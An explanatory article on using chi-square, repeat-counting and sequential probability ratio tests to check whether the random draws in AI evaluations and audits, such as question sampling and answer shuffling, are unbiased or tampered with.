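# Testing random draws in AI evaluation for bias and tampering with chi-square and sequential tests

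## Where AI evaluation draws at random, and what a test of the draws asks

An AI evaluation measures what an AI model can do, or how it behaves, by giving it a set of tasks and scoring its answers. In an audit, someone other than the model's developer carries out or checks that measurement. Both depend on chance at several points. Evaluators may pick a few hundred questions from a benchmark of several thousand, shuffle the answer options, and read only a fraction of the transcripts. Their results hold for the whole benchmark, or for all the transcripts, only if the picks were as random as they intended. Statisticians have long tested whether dice and lotteries are random, and the same tests work here.

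### Fair and loaded dice

A fair six-sided die shows each face with probability 1/6. Those six probabilities are its *null distribution*, the probabilities the rolls should have if nothing is wrong. A loaded die has different probabilities. A tester can't observe these probabilities directly, so they roll the die and work out whether a fair one could plausibly have produced the results.

Suppose the tester suspects that the die favours six, rolls it ten times and gets five sixes. A fair die gives five or more sixes in ten rolls about 1.5 percent of the time. This is the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one seen if the null distribution holds. It is not the probability that the die is fair, which also depends on how common loaded dice are. The 1.5 percent figure applies only if the tester chose to count sixes before rolling. A tester who would have found five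 of any other face equally suspicious should report about 9 percent.

One possible rule is to reject any die that shows five or more sixes in ten rolls. The rule's *false-alarm rate*, the probability that it rejects a sound die, is 1.5 percent. Its *power*, the probability that it catches a bias of a stated size, is only 21 percent against a die that lands on six a third of the time, twice as often as it should. Power depends on the number of rolls, so a pass means little without knowing that number. With 100 rolls and a threshold of 26 sixes, the false-alarm rate is about 1 percent and the power against the same die is about 95 percent.

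All these figures assume that the rolls are independent and identically distributed (*i.i.d.*), meaning that no roll affects another and all have the same probabilities. Cards dealt from a pack are not independent. The first card is an ace with probability 4/52, but if it is an ace, the second is an ace with probability 3/51. Questions drawn from a benchmark without replacement are not independent either, though the dependence is slight when the sample is a small part of the benchmark.

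Computers usually draw random numbers with a *pseudorandom generator* rather than a physical source such as a die. As Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) explain in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, the generator feeds a starting value, the *seed*, into a deterministic algorithm that produces a sequence of random-looking numbers. For example, a toy generator might multiply the current number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from the seed 7, it always gives 6, 1, 8, 11. Real generators produce sequences that look far more random, but they are also deterministic, so anyone who knows the algorithm and the seed can predict every number.

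### The draws in one evaluation

Suppose a language model takes a multiple-choice science test in Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). A *draw* is one random choice that the evaluation pipeline makes, with probabilities that its design fixes in advance.

Evaluators start by choosing questions. According to UK AISI's *Datasets*, Inspect can shuffle a dataset, with a seed if the user supplies one, and can take a slice of it, such as the first 100 items. If the dataset is shuffled first, the slice is a random draw. Otherwise, it is just the top of the file, which may be all biology questions if the file is sorted by subject.

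Suppose the benchmark has four subject pools of equal size and the evaluators draw 400 questions. They expect about 100 from each pool but get 132, 96, 88 and 84. Some unevenness is normal, just as a fair die rarely shows each face exactly ten times in sixty rolls. Whether this much is normal is hard to judge by eye, so the evaluators need a chi-square test.

An evaluation may also draw questions at other stages. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, recommends that evaluators who tune their prompts split the benchmark. As a starting point, it suggests a handful of items for exploration, 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent that nobody looks at until the final run. A random split is a draw, and so is the choice of solved examples to put in the prompt. lm-evaluation-harness,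 another widely used program for running benchmarks, picks these examples at random by default but can take the first few instead, as its *your first task* shows.

Evaluations can also randomize the order of the answer options. GPQA Diamond is a set of hard science questions with four options each, and the research group Epoch AI has run it with code that tadamcz published as *Epoch AI GPQA implementation (based on inspect_evals)*. The code lists the correct answer first, then shuffles the options without setting a seed. It shuffles each question's options once, when it loads the dataset, and then puts each question to the model 16 times. A hundred questions would therefore produce 1,600 rows of results but only 100 draws of the answer order, and a tester who counted each row as a draw would think the evidence 16 times stronger than it is.

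Multiple-choice answers can be graded without judgement, but open-ended answers need a person or, often, a second language model to grade them. Evaluators with several graders may assign them to items at random. They may also randomly assign the models under test to items if running every model on every item costs too much. The model that answers an item may not be the one that was drawn. In Inspect, for example, users can name fallback models that take over when a model's safety classifiers refuse a request.

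A language model generates text through a series of draws. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and separate code called the *token sampler* picks one. UK AISI's *Options* lists settings that reshape these probabilities before the pick. Temperature flattens or sharpens them, and top-k and top-p cut off unlikely tokens. Another setting, available for OpenAI models, makes the server generate several completions and return only the one with the highest probability per token. Testing that output against the plain token probabilities would reveal a bias that the user had requested.

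Last, people read some of the transcripts. Under the network's guidance, evaluators should check AI graders, and the automatic scanners that search transcripts for cheating, against human labels on a "representative sample", which in practice calls for a random draw. They should also read transcripts of failed or anomalous runs in particular. This is good advice, but those transcripts are not chosen at random, and if a reviewer mixes them into the random sample without marking them, the sample can no longer be used to test the draw.

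| Draw | Null distribution | What the log must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Every eligible question has the same chance, so each pool's expected share of the sample is its share of the benchmark | IDs and pools of all eligible questions; IDs drawn, in order; sample size |
| Order of answer options | With four options, the correct answer lands on each letter with probability 1/4 | Options as shown; correct letter; which rows share one shuffle |
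| Graders or models assigned to items | Each has its planned probability, whatever the item | The eligible graders or models; the one assigned; the one that did the work |
| Tokens | The model's probabilities at that position, after temperature and cut-offs | Those probabilities; the token chosen; all sampler settings |
| Transcripts for human review | Every transcript has the same chance | IDs of all transcripts, crashed runs included; IDs drawn; those added on purpose |

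Each row of the log needs to list the candidates that could have been drawn, as well as those that were. Evaluators easily lose the full list because computing a score doesn't require it.

The fields in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* include the sample IDs, the limit on the number of samples, the options and correct answer for each question, the models in each role, and the version of the code, with a flag for uncommitted changes. Inspect's logs contain less detail about shuffling. If the user passes a seed on the command line, the log can record it. If the task's own code shuffles the dataset, the dataset record shows only that it was shuffled, and a tester must look for the seed in the code. A statistical test is still possible without the seed because it needs only the results of the draws, but no one can recompute the draw exactly.

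A tester who wants to know whether some questions turn up too often over many runs needs permanent question IDs. When a dataset has no IDs of its own, Inspect numbers the questions 1, 2, 3 and so on. After a shuffle, number 17 may be a different question in each run, and UK AISI's *Log Files* warns that matching questions between runs by these numbers then does not work correctly.

Tokens are the hardest draws to reconstruct. Inspect users can get probabilities for no more than the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and only from some providers. They can't get any for Anthropic's or Google's models, so the logs for those models don't include the null distribution of each token.

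### Draws and outcomes

An *outcome* is what evaluators observe after the draws, such as a pass, a fail or a score. Nobody fixes its probabilities in advance, and evaluators run the evaluation because they don't know how likely the model is to pass.

Outcomes also vary at random, and this variation is easily confused with the draws themselves. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran AI coding agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks, ten times in each of twelve configurations, changing nothing between the ten runs. The best and worst runs of a configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent solved anywhere from 19.8 to 25.2 percent of the tasks at temperature zero, where the sampler should always take the most likely token and so add no randomness. The variation that remains at temperature zero comes from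 sources such as hardware rounding and the way servers batch requests. No designer chose a distribution for it, so there is nothing to test it against.

An evaluator can still test outcomes against a hypothesis, for instance that the model passes as often as it did last month. But the comparison figure is a noisy measurement, and a rejection has many innocent explanations. In the same experiments, another agent's average pass rate was 31.4 percent at temperature 1 and 20.4 percent at temperature 0. A changed setting can move a score by more than most people tampering with it would risk. A changed temperature or a worse model cannot explain a very uneven split among 400 questions drawn from four equal pools, because the draw took place before the model received any questions.

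Draws matter only because they affect scores, and the effect can be too small to notice. NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute, estimates the difficulty of questions in GPQA Diamond from the results of 22 language models. Chemistry was harder than physics or biology, so the mix of subjects affects the score. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of questions correctly in the pool that supplied 132 of the 400, and 70 percent in the other three. With equal shares it would score 75 percent; with the shares actually drawn it can expect 76.6. The standard error of a score on 400 questions is about 2 points, so a 1.6-point difference would not look suspicious, but the problem could show in the pool counts.

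### Accident and tampering

A skewed draw can come from a bug or from a person, and the tests deal with these very differently.

Bugs are often easy to detect. If someone deleted the shuffling line from the GPQA code above, the correct answer would be A on every question, and a tester would notice within a dozen questions. According to a comment in the same file, Inspect's own shuffle option should not be used there because at the time it altered the messages as well. Other bugs are harder to detect. The default seeds in lm-evaluation-harness' *CLI Reference* are fixed at 0, 1234, 1234 and 1234. Any single run with them may look random, but someone who runs the program ten times without changing them can get the same draws each time, and pooling those runs would make a harmless imbalance look like overwhelming evidence of bias. Still, a bug does not adapt to the test, so a tester who checks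 the right feature of enough draws will find it.

A tamperer can adapt to the tests. Prabhu and colleagues make a similar distinction for machine-learning software in general, between existing weaknesses, such as constant seeds or seeds taken from the system clock, and attackers who deliberately corrupt a library. Even when the weaknesses don't bias the draws, they let an outsider work them out in advance. As far as Prabhu and colleagues know, none of the machine-learning frameworks they studied runs a battery of statistical tests on its random number generators. Such testing would take little effort and help guard against bugs, but it would do less against an attacker who knew which tests were used.

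The 400-question example shows why. Suppose the *audited party*, the organisation whose model is being tested, controls the draw and knows that the auditor will compare the four pool counts. It can take close to 100 questions from each pool, choosing ones its model gets right. Taking exactly 100 from each would look suspicious, because an honest draw would do that only about once in 7,900 attempts. Counts of 104, 97, 101 and 98 would look ordinary and pass the test. To catch this, the auditor would have to check something the audited party had not thought to balance, such as how hard the chosen questions are within each pool, or stop the audited party from controlling the draw.

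## Testing a finished batch of draws with chi-square

The evaluators in the running example expected about 100 questions from each of four subject pools and got 132, 96, 88 and 84. To judge whether a fair draw could plausibly produce these counts, they need a single number that measures how uneven the four counts are, and they need to know how large that number gets by chance. *On the criterion that a given system of deviations from the probable* (Karl Pearson, 1900) provides both.

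### Pearson's statistic

For each category, the tester subtracts the expected count from the observed count, squares the difference and divides the result by the expected count. The sum of these values over all categories is the *chi-square statistic*.

| Pool | Observed | Expected | Difference | Difference squared, divided by expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 132 | 100 | +32 | 10.24 |
| Second | 96 | 100 | −4 | 0.16 |
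| Third | 88 | 100 | −12 | 1.44 |
| Fourth | 84 | 100 | −16 | 2.56 |
| Total | 400 | 400 | 0 | 14.40 |

Squaring the differences stops surpluses and shortfalls from cancelling out. Dividing by the expected count accounts for the category's size, since a surplus of 32 questions is large when 100 were expected but trivial when 10,000 were.

Each pool's count is the sum of 400 yes-or-no results, one per draw. Over many fair samples, this sum closely follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 8.7. The four counts must add up to 400, so any three determine the fourth. The number of counts that can vary freely, called the *degrees of freedom*, is therefore three here, and in general it is one less than the number of categories.

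Pearson treated the three free deviations as the coordinates of a point. Equally probable samples then lie on an ellipsoid centred on the perfectly even result. Pearson rescaled the axes to turn the ellipsoid into a sphere, whose squared radius is the sum above, taken over all four pools. The p-value is the share of the total probability that lies outside the sphere through the observed sample. After the rescaling, the three coordinates are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The statistic therefore behaves like the sum of three squared draws from that curve, which has a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. This distribution is an approximation because real counts are whole numbers and only roughly bell-shaped.

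The mean of a chi-square distribution equals its degrees of freedom, so fair samples from four pools give a statistic of 3 on average. According to a table in Huang's lecture notes, *Testing Goodness of Fit Using Chi-Square*, 5 percent of fair samples with three degrees of freedom exceed 7.81, 1 percent exceed 11.34 and 0.1 percent exceed 16.27. The p-value for 14.4 is 0.0024, so about one fair sample in 400 would be at least this uneven. In Python, `scipy.stats.chisquare([132, 96, 88, 84])` returns the statistic and the p-value. The calculation treats the questions as i.i.d. draws, which is close enough if the 400 are a small part of the benchmark.

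A tester who chose a false-alarm rate of 5 percent or 1 percent beforehand would reject this draw. The first pool contributes 10.24 of the 14.4, so they should look for the cause there first.

The pools can differ in size. If one subject makes up 40 percent of the benchmark, its expected count is 160, and the rest of the calculation is the same. LibreTexts' *Testing for goodness of fit using chi square* applies the test to unequal groups, checking whether 275 jurors could be a random draw from a city's registered voters.

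### Weldon's dice

Pearson's first example used data from the English biologist Raphael Weldon, who in 1894 had thrown twelve dice 26,306 times and counted the fives and sixes in each throw. Pearson sorted the throws into 13 groups, one for each count from zero to twelve, and compared the size of each group with the number expected from fair dice. Fives and sixes came up too often. For example, 3,067 throws had six dice showing a five or a six, where Pearson expected 2,927. The chi-square statistic was 43.87 and the p-value was 0.000016.

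Over the whole experiment, fives and sixes made up 33.77 percent of the faces instead of 33.33 percent. At Weldon's suggestion, Pearson recalculated the expected counts using 33.77 percent. The statistic fell to 17.78, with a p-value of 0.12, so the throws were consistent with dice that had a small, constant bias. Statisticians today would subtract another degree of freedom because Pearson estimated the 33.77 percent from the same data, which would lower the p-value to about 0.09. Testers of evaluation draws rarely need this correction, since the pipeline's design fixes the probabilities.

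According to Huang, Pearson attributed the bias to the pips. Makers of cheap dice hollow out the pips, so the face with six is lighter than the opposite face, which has one, and should land on top more often.

In 2009 Zacariah Labby repeated Weldon's experiment at the University of Chicago with a homemade machine that threw the dice, photographed them and counted the pips. *Weldon's Dice Experiment, New Editors, and Much More* (Larsen, 2010) recounts that Labby built it for a course on the history of statistics. A throw took about 20 seconds, so the machine needed a little over six days to match Weldon's 26,306 throws. It also recorded every face, which Weldon had not done. With fair dice, the expected count for each face was 52,612. Ones came up 53,222 times and sixes 53,285 times, while the other four faces came up less often than expected. The chi-square statistic was 24.73 with five degrees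 of freedom, for a p-value of 0.00016.

Labby's dice were therefore biased too, but in a different way. If hollow pips had caused the bias, ones should have been rare. Labby's dice were slightly shorter between the one and the six than along the other two axes, which suggests that those two faces were larger than the others. Weldon's dice may still have had a different fault.

If Labby had counted fives and sixes together, as Weldon did, he would have missed the bias. The two faces came up 105,529 times in total, against 105,224 expected, and fair dice differ from the expected count by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The shortage of fives cancelled more than half of the surplus of sixes. Evaluators who keep only the pool counts could miss a bias in the same way. If they record the ID of every question drawn, they can regroup the draws later by difficulty, length or position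 in the file.

### Small expected counts

The almost empty group for throws with eleven fives or sixes contributed 9 of the 43.87 in Pearson's chi-square statistic. Pearson expected one such throw, and Weldon saw four. Merging the groups for ten, eleven and twelve lowers the statistic to about 36 and raises the p-value more than fivefold, to about 0.00009. This p-value is still small enough to reject the hypothesis that the dice were fair.

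Small expected counts can mislead a tester more when the evidence is weaker. Suppose 2 percent of an evaluation's transcripts come from crashed runs, and a reviewer draws 50 transcripts at random and finds four crashes. The expected counts are 1 and 49, the statistic is 9.18, and the chi-square curve with one degree of freedom gives a p-value of 0.0024. The exact probability of four or more crashes is 0.018, more than seven times as large. The approximation fails because a count with an expected value of 1 can't fall below zero but can reach 3 or 4, so its distribution is far from bell-shaped.

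The usual rule of thumb is that every expected count should be at least 5, but this is often stricter than necessary, especially when the categories are equally likely. Freeman's *Multinomial Simulations* gives the example of a die rolled 20 times, with face counts of 2, 1, 4, 4, 3 and 6. Each expected count is only 3.3, yet the chi-square curve gives a p-value of 0.467, close to the 0.475 from Freeman's simulation.

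Modern computers make the approximation unnecessary in any case. There are about 10.8 million ways to divide 400 draws among four pools, and a program can go through them all and add up the probabilities of those at least as extreme as the observed one. This is the exact multinomial test. With more categories the number of possibilities becomes unmanageable, and simulation is easier:

1. Calculate the statistic for the real sample.
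2. Have a computer draw 9,999 samples of the same size from the null distribution, and calculate the statistic for each.
3. Count the simulated samples whose statistic is at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by 10,000.

The result is the p-value. Adding 1 counts the real sample among the possibilities and prevents a p-value of zero. The simulation should use a different random number generator from the one under test, or at least a different seed.

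Simulation also lets the tester use another measure of extremeness. Freeman ranks samples by their probability under the null distribution, and a tester could equally use the largest count. The tester needs to choose the measure before seeing the data. They also need to decide in advance how to merge small categories, because someone who tries several groupings can usually find one that gives the answer they want.

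### Testing for a particular bias

The chi-square test checks for unevenness of any kind. A tester who suspects a specific bias can use a more sensitive test that checks for that bias alone. Suppose the tester had worried before the draw that the code would favour the first pool, perhaps because it comes first in the file. They can ignore how the other 268 questions are divided and calculate the probability that a fair draw takes 132 or more from the first pool. This is a one-category binomial test, like the count of sixes in the previous section. Its p-value is about 0.0002, a twelfth of the chi-square test's.

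As with the die, a tester who would have been equally suspicious of a surplus in any other pool should multiply the p-value by four and report 0.0008.

Weldon's data show the same gain. Fives and sixes came up 106,602 times in total against 105,224 expected, a surplus of 5.2 standard deviations. Fair dice would deviate that far from the expected count, in either direction, about twice in ten million experiments. Pearson's chi-square test on 13 groups gave a probability about 80 times larger because it was also sensitive to many patterns unrelated to an overall surplus.

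A narrow test can't detect bias in whatever it leaves out, as Labby's fives and sixes showed. Evaluators who have both a specific worry and a general one can run a test for each, at half the intended false-alarm rate.

### Fits that are too good

A very small statistic can also be a sign of tampering. In 1936 the statistician R. A. Fisher added up the chi-square statistics from Gregor Mendel's pea experiments and found that chance would produce such close agreement with theory only about 7 times in 100,000. Fisher suspected that someone had adjusted the counts.

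In the previous section, an audited party that controlled the draw produced counts of 104, 97, 101 and 98. The chi-square statistic is 0.30, and about 4 percent of fair samples are at least that even, so one such sample is only weak evidence of tampering. But the statistics and degrees of freedom from independent samples can be added together. If the party reported ten samples that each had a statistic of 0.30, the total would be 3.0 with 30 degrees of freedom, and fair draws would produce a total that low less than once in ten billion attempts.

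Counts can match the expected proportions suspiciously closely for innocent reasons. The pipeline may take exactly 100 questions from each pool by design, so the pool counts aren't random and the tester is using the wrong null distribution. A sample that includes most of the benchmark will also match its proportions closely.

The counts can also look right when the order isn't random. A program that takes one question from each pool in turn will end with exactly 100 from each, though it never chooses a pool at random. To catch this, a tester can use features of the sequence as the categories. Pearson sorted 4,274 roulette results from Monte Carlo by how many times in a row the same colour had come up, and got a p-value of about 10⁻²⁹. A result like that rules out a fair wheel with accurate records, but the fault could lie with the wheel or with the person who recorded the numbers.

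### How many draws are needed

To plan a test, the tester picks a bias worth catching and writes down each category's probability under that bias, *p*, and under the null distribution, *p₀*. With *n* draws, the bias raises the average value of the statistic by about *n* × Σ(*p* − *p₀*)²/*p₀*. With four categories and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, this increase must reach about 10.9 for the test to have 80 percent power.

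Suppose the true probabilities are those of the running example, 33, 24, 22 and 21 percent. Their differences from 0.25 are 0.08, −0.01, −0.03 and −0.04. The squares of these differences add up to 0.009, and dividing by 0.25 gives 0.036. The tester therefore needs about 300 draws (10.9/0.036).

| True probabilities of the four categories | Σ(*p* − *p₀*)²/*p₀* | Draws for 80% power | Power with 400 draws |
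|---|---|---|---|
| One at 35%, the rest equal | 0.0533 | 200 | 98% |
| 33%, 24%, 22%, 21% | 0.0360 | 300 | 90% |
| One at 30%, the rest equal | 0.0133 | 820 | 47% |
| One at 27%, the rest equal | 0.0021 | 5,100 | 11% |
| One at 26%, the rest equal | 0.0005 | 20,400 | 6% |

The number of draws needed grows with the inverse square of the bias, so detecting half the bias takes four times as many draws. With 400 draws, the test will miss a subject that comes up 27 percent of the time instead of 25 percent about nine times in ten. In the last row, the power is barely above the false-alarm rate. The first row also applies to the order of answer options. A shuffling bug that puts the correct answer under A 35 percent of the time takes about 200 questions to detect, roughly the number in GPQA Diamond.

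The figure of 10.9 depends on the false-alarm rate and the number of categories. It rises to 15.5 at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. At 5 percent, it is 7.8 for two categories and 15.7 for ten. These figures assume that the tester fixes the number of draws in advance and runs the test once, because repeatedly testing incoming data raises the false-alarm rate.

A tester who plans a follow-up using the bias measured in the first sample may make it too small. With four pools, luck alone adds about 3 to the statistic, so 11.4 is a better estimate of the bias's contribution in the running example than 14.4. Using that figure, a repeat needs about 380 draws for 80 percent power, not 300. Even 380 may be too few if the tester decided to follow up only because the first result looked bad.

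Whether it's worth collecting 5,100 draws to detect a small bias depends on how much the bias changes the score. Suppose again that the model gets 90 percent of questions right in one pool and 70 percent in the others. Drawing the easy pool 27 percent of the time adds 0.4 percentage points to the expected score. In a fair sample of 400 draws, chance variation in the pool counts moves the score by about as much, so an evaluator who runs the benchmark once can tolerate the bias. An evaluator who averages hundreds of runs can't ignore it, because the chance variation averages out and the bias remains. By then, though, they have enough draws to detect it.

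With enough draws, a test will also reject biases too small to matter. Labby's sixes came up 16.88 percent of the time instead of 16.67 percent. Detecting a bias that small takes about 200,000 rolls of a single die, far more than most board games involve. A tester should report the observed shares along with the p-value so that readers can see how large the bias is.

Software can also contain biases that are large enough to matter and easy to find. Prabhu and colleagues point out that a sound random number generator does not guarantee sound draws, because the code that converts its output to the required distribution may be wrong. Suppose a script picks one of 100 questions by taking a random byte (a number from 0 to 255) and keeping the remainder after dividing by 100. Three bytes lead to each of questions 0 to 55, but only two lead to each of questions 56 to 99. The first group makes up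 56 percent of the questions but gets 66 percent of the draws. A test that compares the two groups has 80 percent power with about 210 draws. If the script starts from a 64-bit number instead, the bias remains but is too small for any feasible test to find.

### Thousands of categories

So far the categories have been subjects or answer letters, but a tester might also want to know whether each question has the same chance of selection. With 1,000 draws from a benchmark of 10,000 questions, the expected count for each question is 0.1, and most questions will not appear.

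A tester can sort the questions into a few groups and run the ordinary test. Each extra category adds noise, and Pearson warned that with a very large number of groups the test "becomes illusory". With 10,000 categories, the statistic for fair draws has a standard deviation of about 141, so a bias must add about 350 to the average for the test to have 80 percent power, compared with 10.9 for four categories. Suppose the subjects have the running example's 33, 24, 22 and 21 percent, with every question in a subject equally likely. The tester can detect this bias with about 300 draws by counting subjects, but would need nearly 10,000 by counting questions.

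Grouping questions reveals a bias only if the bias changes how often some groups are drawn. If a script keeps the first 5,000 lines of a 10,000-question file before shuffling, instead of after, the other half of the benchmark can never be drawn. But if the file is in no particular order, both halves contain about the same mix of subjects, and the pool counts will look fine.

The tester can find this bug by counting repeats. If a program draws 1,000 times with replacement, so that it can pick the same question again, there are 499,500 pairs of draws. In a fair draw from 10,000 questions, each pair matches with probability 1 in 10,000, so the tester should see about 50 repeated pairs, counting a question drawn three times as three pairs. If only 5,000 questions are available, the expected number doubles to about 100. The fair count typically varies by about 7 in either direction. If the tester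 rejects the draw at 63 or more repeated pairs, the test has a false-alarm rate of about 4 percent and will almost never miss the bug. The tester doesn't need to know which questions are missing or how the benchmark is organised.

Counting repeated pairs is equivalent to the chi-square test when all categories are equally likely, because the statistic then depends only on the number of pairs. In this example, it equals 9,000 plus 20 times that number. Counting the pairs is simpler, and the tester can get a reliable p-value by simulating fair draws. If the design gives the questions unequal probabilities, the expected number of repeated pairs is the total number of pairs of draws times the sum of the squared probabilities. The count is less useful in that case, because a faulty draw can happen to produce the expected number of repeats.

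Most evaluations draw without replacement, so no question repeats within a sample, but the tester can count how many questions samples from different runs share. Two fair samples of 500 from 10,000 questions should share about 25, give or take 5. If both runs draw from only the same half of the benchmark, the samples will share about 50. If they share all 500, both runs probably used the same seed, which can happen with the fixed default seeds in lm-evaluation-harness.

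### How far repeats can go

Theoretical computer scientists have worked out how many draws this kind of test needs. In *uniformity testing*, as *Sparse Uniformity Testing* (2021) defines it, the tester sees i.i.d. draws from *k* categories and must decide whether all categories are equally likely or the distribution is at least a distance *ε* from uniform. The distance is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of categories. In the example with half the benchmark missing, the missing questions have a total probability of 0 instead of 1/2, so *ε* is 1/2.

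Liam Paninski's *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely sampled discrete data* (2008) showed that the number of draws needed grows as √*k*/*ε*². The test counts the categories that appear exactly once, which gives nearly the same information as counting repeats when the draws are sparse. Clément Canonne's *A Survey on Distribution Testing* covers this result and later tests that achieve the same rate.

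The formula comes from comparing the extra repeated pairs caused by bias with the variation expected by chance. A bias at distance *ε* multiplies the expected number of repeated pairs by at least 1 + 4*ε*², which is 2 when *ε* is 1/2. A fair draw gives about *n*²/2*k* repeated pairs, and this number varies by chance by about its square root, *n*/√(2*k*). The bias is detectable when the extra pairs, at least 4*ε*² × *n*²/2*k*, are a few times larger than this variation. Solving for *n* gives a multiple of √*k*/*ε*².

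For 10,000 questions and *ε* = 1/2, √*k*/*ε*² is 400. The theorem does not specify the constant that multiplies this, but here it is close to 1. With 400 draws, the tester should see about 8 repeated pairs if the draw is fair and 16 if half the questions are missing. Rejecting at 14 or more pairs gives a false-alarm rate of about 3.5 percent and a power of about 70 percent. Estimating the whole distribution to the same accuracy, which would show where the draw is uneven, would take on the order of *k*/*ε*² draws, or 40,000.

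Small biases still take many draws to detect. At *ε* = 0.1 the formula gives 10,000 draws, and at *ε* = 0.01 it gives a million. A bias of *ε* = 0.01 arises if 100 of the 10,000 questions can never be drawn. This is a realistic case, since someone might remove the questions on which a model does worst.

An auditor who suspects particular questions needs far fewer draws. If they list the 100 hardest questions in advance, a fair draw with replacement should pick one of them 1 percent of the time. The probability that 300 fair draws miss all 100 is just under 5 percent, so if none of them appears in 300 draws, the auditor can reject the hypothesis of fair draws at the 5 percent level.

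Counting repeated pairs is also a poor way to find one question that comes up far too often. *Sparse Uniformity Testing* deals mainly with this kind of bias, which is confined to a few categories. Suppose a single question has a probability of 0.5 percent, fifty times its fair share. In 1,000 draws it will appear about five times and add about 12 repeated pairs to the expected 50, and the 63-pair rule will catch the bias only about 40 percent of the time. A test based on the largest count, which rejects the batch if any question appears four or more times, has about the same false-alarm rate and catches the bias about 73 percent of the time.

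## Monitoring draws as they arrive with sequential tests

Many pipelines make random draws continually. A developer may pick transcripts for human review every day, or shuffle answer options in hundreds of evaluation runs a month. Evaluators want to detect a fault soon after it starts, but if they rerun the chi-square test whenever new draws come in, each rerun adds to the risk of a false alarm.

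### Repeated looks

Suppose a tester compares the count for the first pool with the combined count for the other three, using a test with one degree of freedom. They repeat the test at regular intervals and reject the draw the first time the p-value falls below 5 percent. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the false-alarm rates for this practice, which was common in cancer research, and the stricter significance level needed in each test to bring the overall rate back to 5 percent.

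| Equally spaced looks | False-alarm rate if each look uses 5% | Level per look that restores 5% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |
| 100 | 37% | |
| 1,000 | 53% | |
| Unlimited | 100% | None |

Five looks at five independent samples would give at least one false alarm 23 percent of the time. The figure here is 14 percent because each look reuses all the earlier draws, so a sample that looked fine at the fourth look will probably look fine at the fifth. The rate still keeps rising with more looks. Measured in standard deviations, the gap between the observed and expected counts keeps fluctuating as draws accumulate, and it eventually exceeds any fixed limit. Lindon and Malek (2020) point out in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* that a person who stops only when the test rejects is therefore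 certain to reject eventually, even if nothing is wrong.

The stricter levels in the last column work well for a planned series of looks. Pocock applies them to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, with five looks. At the last look, the chi-square statistic was 4.25, which is above the usual 5 percent threshold of 3.84 but below the 5.82 required for five looks. But the tester has to choose the number of looks at the start and can't add a sixth if the fifth is nearly significant. With a *sequential test*, the tester can check the result after every draw and stop at any time without raising the false-alarm rate.

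### Wald's test for a known bias

The best-known sequential test, from Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), requires the tester to name the bias they want to catch. For example, the tester might want an alarm if a subject that should supply 25 percent of the questions supplies 33 percent.

After each draw, the tester divides the probability of the result under the bias by its probability under the null distribution. The quotient is 0.33/0.25, or 1.32, if the question comes from the suspect subject, and 0.67/0.75, or 0.893, if it comes from any other subject. The product of these quotients over all draws so far is the *likelihood ratio*. Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying, so in practice the tester adds 0.278 for each question from the suspect subject and subtracts 0.113 for each of the others.

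The tester keeps drawing until the likelihood ratio reaches one of two boundaries. At the upper boundary they raise an alarm, and at the lower one they accept the draws as fair.

The boundaries follow from the error rates. Any sequence of draws that ends at an upper boundary *B* is at least *B* times as probable under the bias as under the null distribution. Summed over all such sequences, this means the test's power is at least *B* times its false-alarm rate. If the tester wants 80 percent power and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, *B* can't be more than 80/5, or 16. By the same argument, the lower boundary can't be less than 20/95, or about 0.21, because the test misses 20 percent of biased sequences and accepts 95 percent of fair ones. Wald's approximation uses these two limits as the boundaries. They would give the planned error rates exactly if the likelihood ratio always landed on a boundary,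 but it usually overshoots slightly, so the true rates differ a little.

The tester can apply the rule by counting the questions drawn from the suspect subject. After *n* draws, the tester raises an alarm if the count is at least 0.289*n* + 7.1 and accepts the draws if it is at most 0.289*n* − 4.0. After 100 draws, for example, the tester raises an alarm if the count is 36 or more, accepts the draws if it is 24 or fewer, and continues the test if it is between 25 and 35.

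The number of draws is now random, but its average is easy to estimate. As Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* explains, the average final value of the log-likelihood ratio equals the average step multiplied by the average number of draws. The calculation for this example is:

| | If biased (33%) | If fair (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average step | 0.33 × 0.278 − 0.67 × 0.113 = 0.0160 | 0.25 × 0.278 − 0.75 × 0.113 = −0.0152 |
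| Average final value | 0.80 × 2.77 − 0.20 × 1.56 = 1.91 | 0.05 × 2.77 − 0.95 × 1.56 = −1.34 |
| Average number of draws | 119 | 88 |

Here 2.77 and −1.56 are the logarithms of the two boundaries. A one-sided test with a fixed sample size needs 192 draws for the same error rates. On average, Wald's test needs 38 percent fewer draws if the subject is over-represented and 54 percent fewer if it is not.

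Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low needs fewer draws on average than the sequential probability ratio test, whether the draws are fair or have the named bias. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, compared it with a test that fixes the number of draws in advance, using an idealised version in which evidence accumulates continuously. When the two error rates are equal, the sequential test needs between 36 and 75 percent fewer draws on average, and 51 percent fewer when both rates are 5 percent. The reduction approaches 75 percent very slowly as the error rates fall, reaching 70 percent only when they are about 2 in 10 million. When the error rates are unequal, there is no guaranteed minimum reduction.

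The optimality result covers only the two shares that the tester named. If the true share is about 29 percent, the likelihood ratio does not tend to move in either direction, and the test takes about 138 draws on average, still fewer than the fixed sample's 192. With error rates of 0.1 percent each, however, the same share would take about 1,520 draws, compared with 1,220 for a fixed sample. Individual runs can also last much longer than the average, so a tester with a limited budget should plan for running out.

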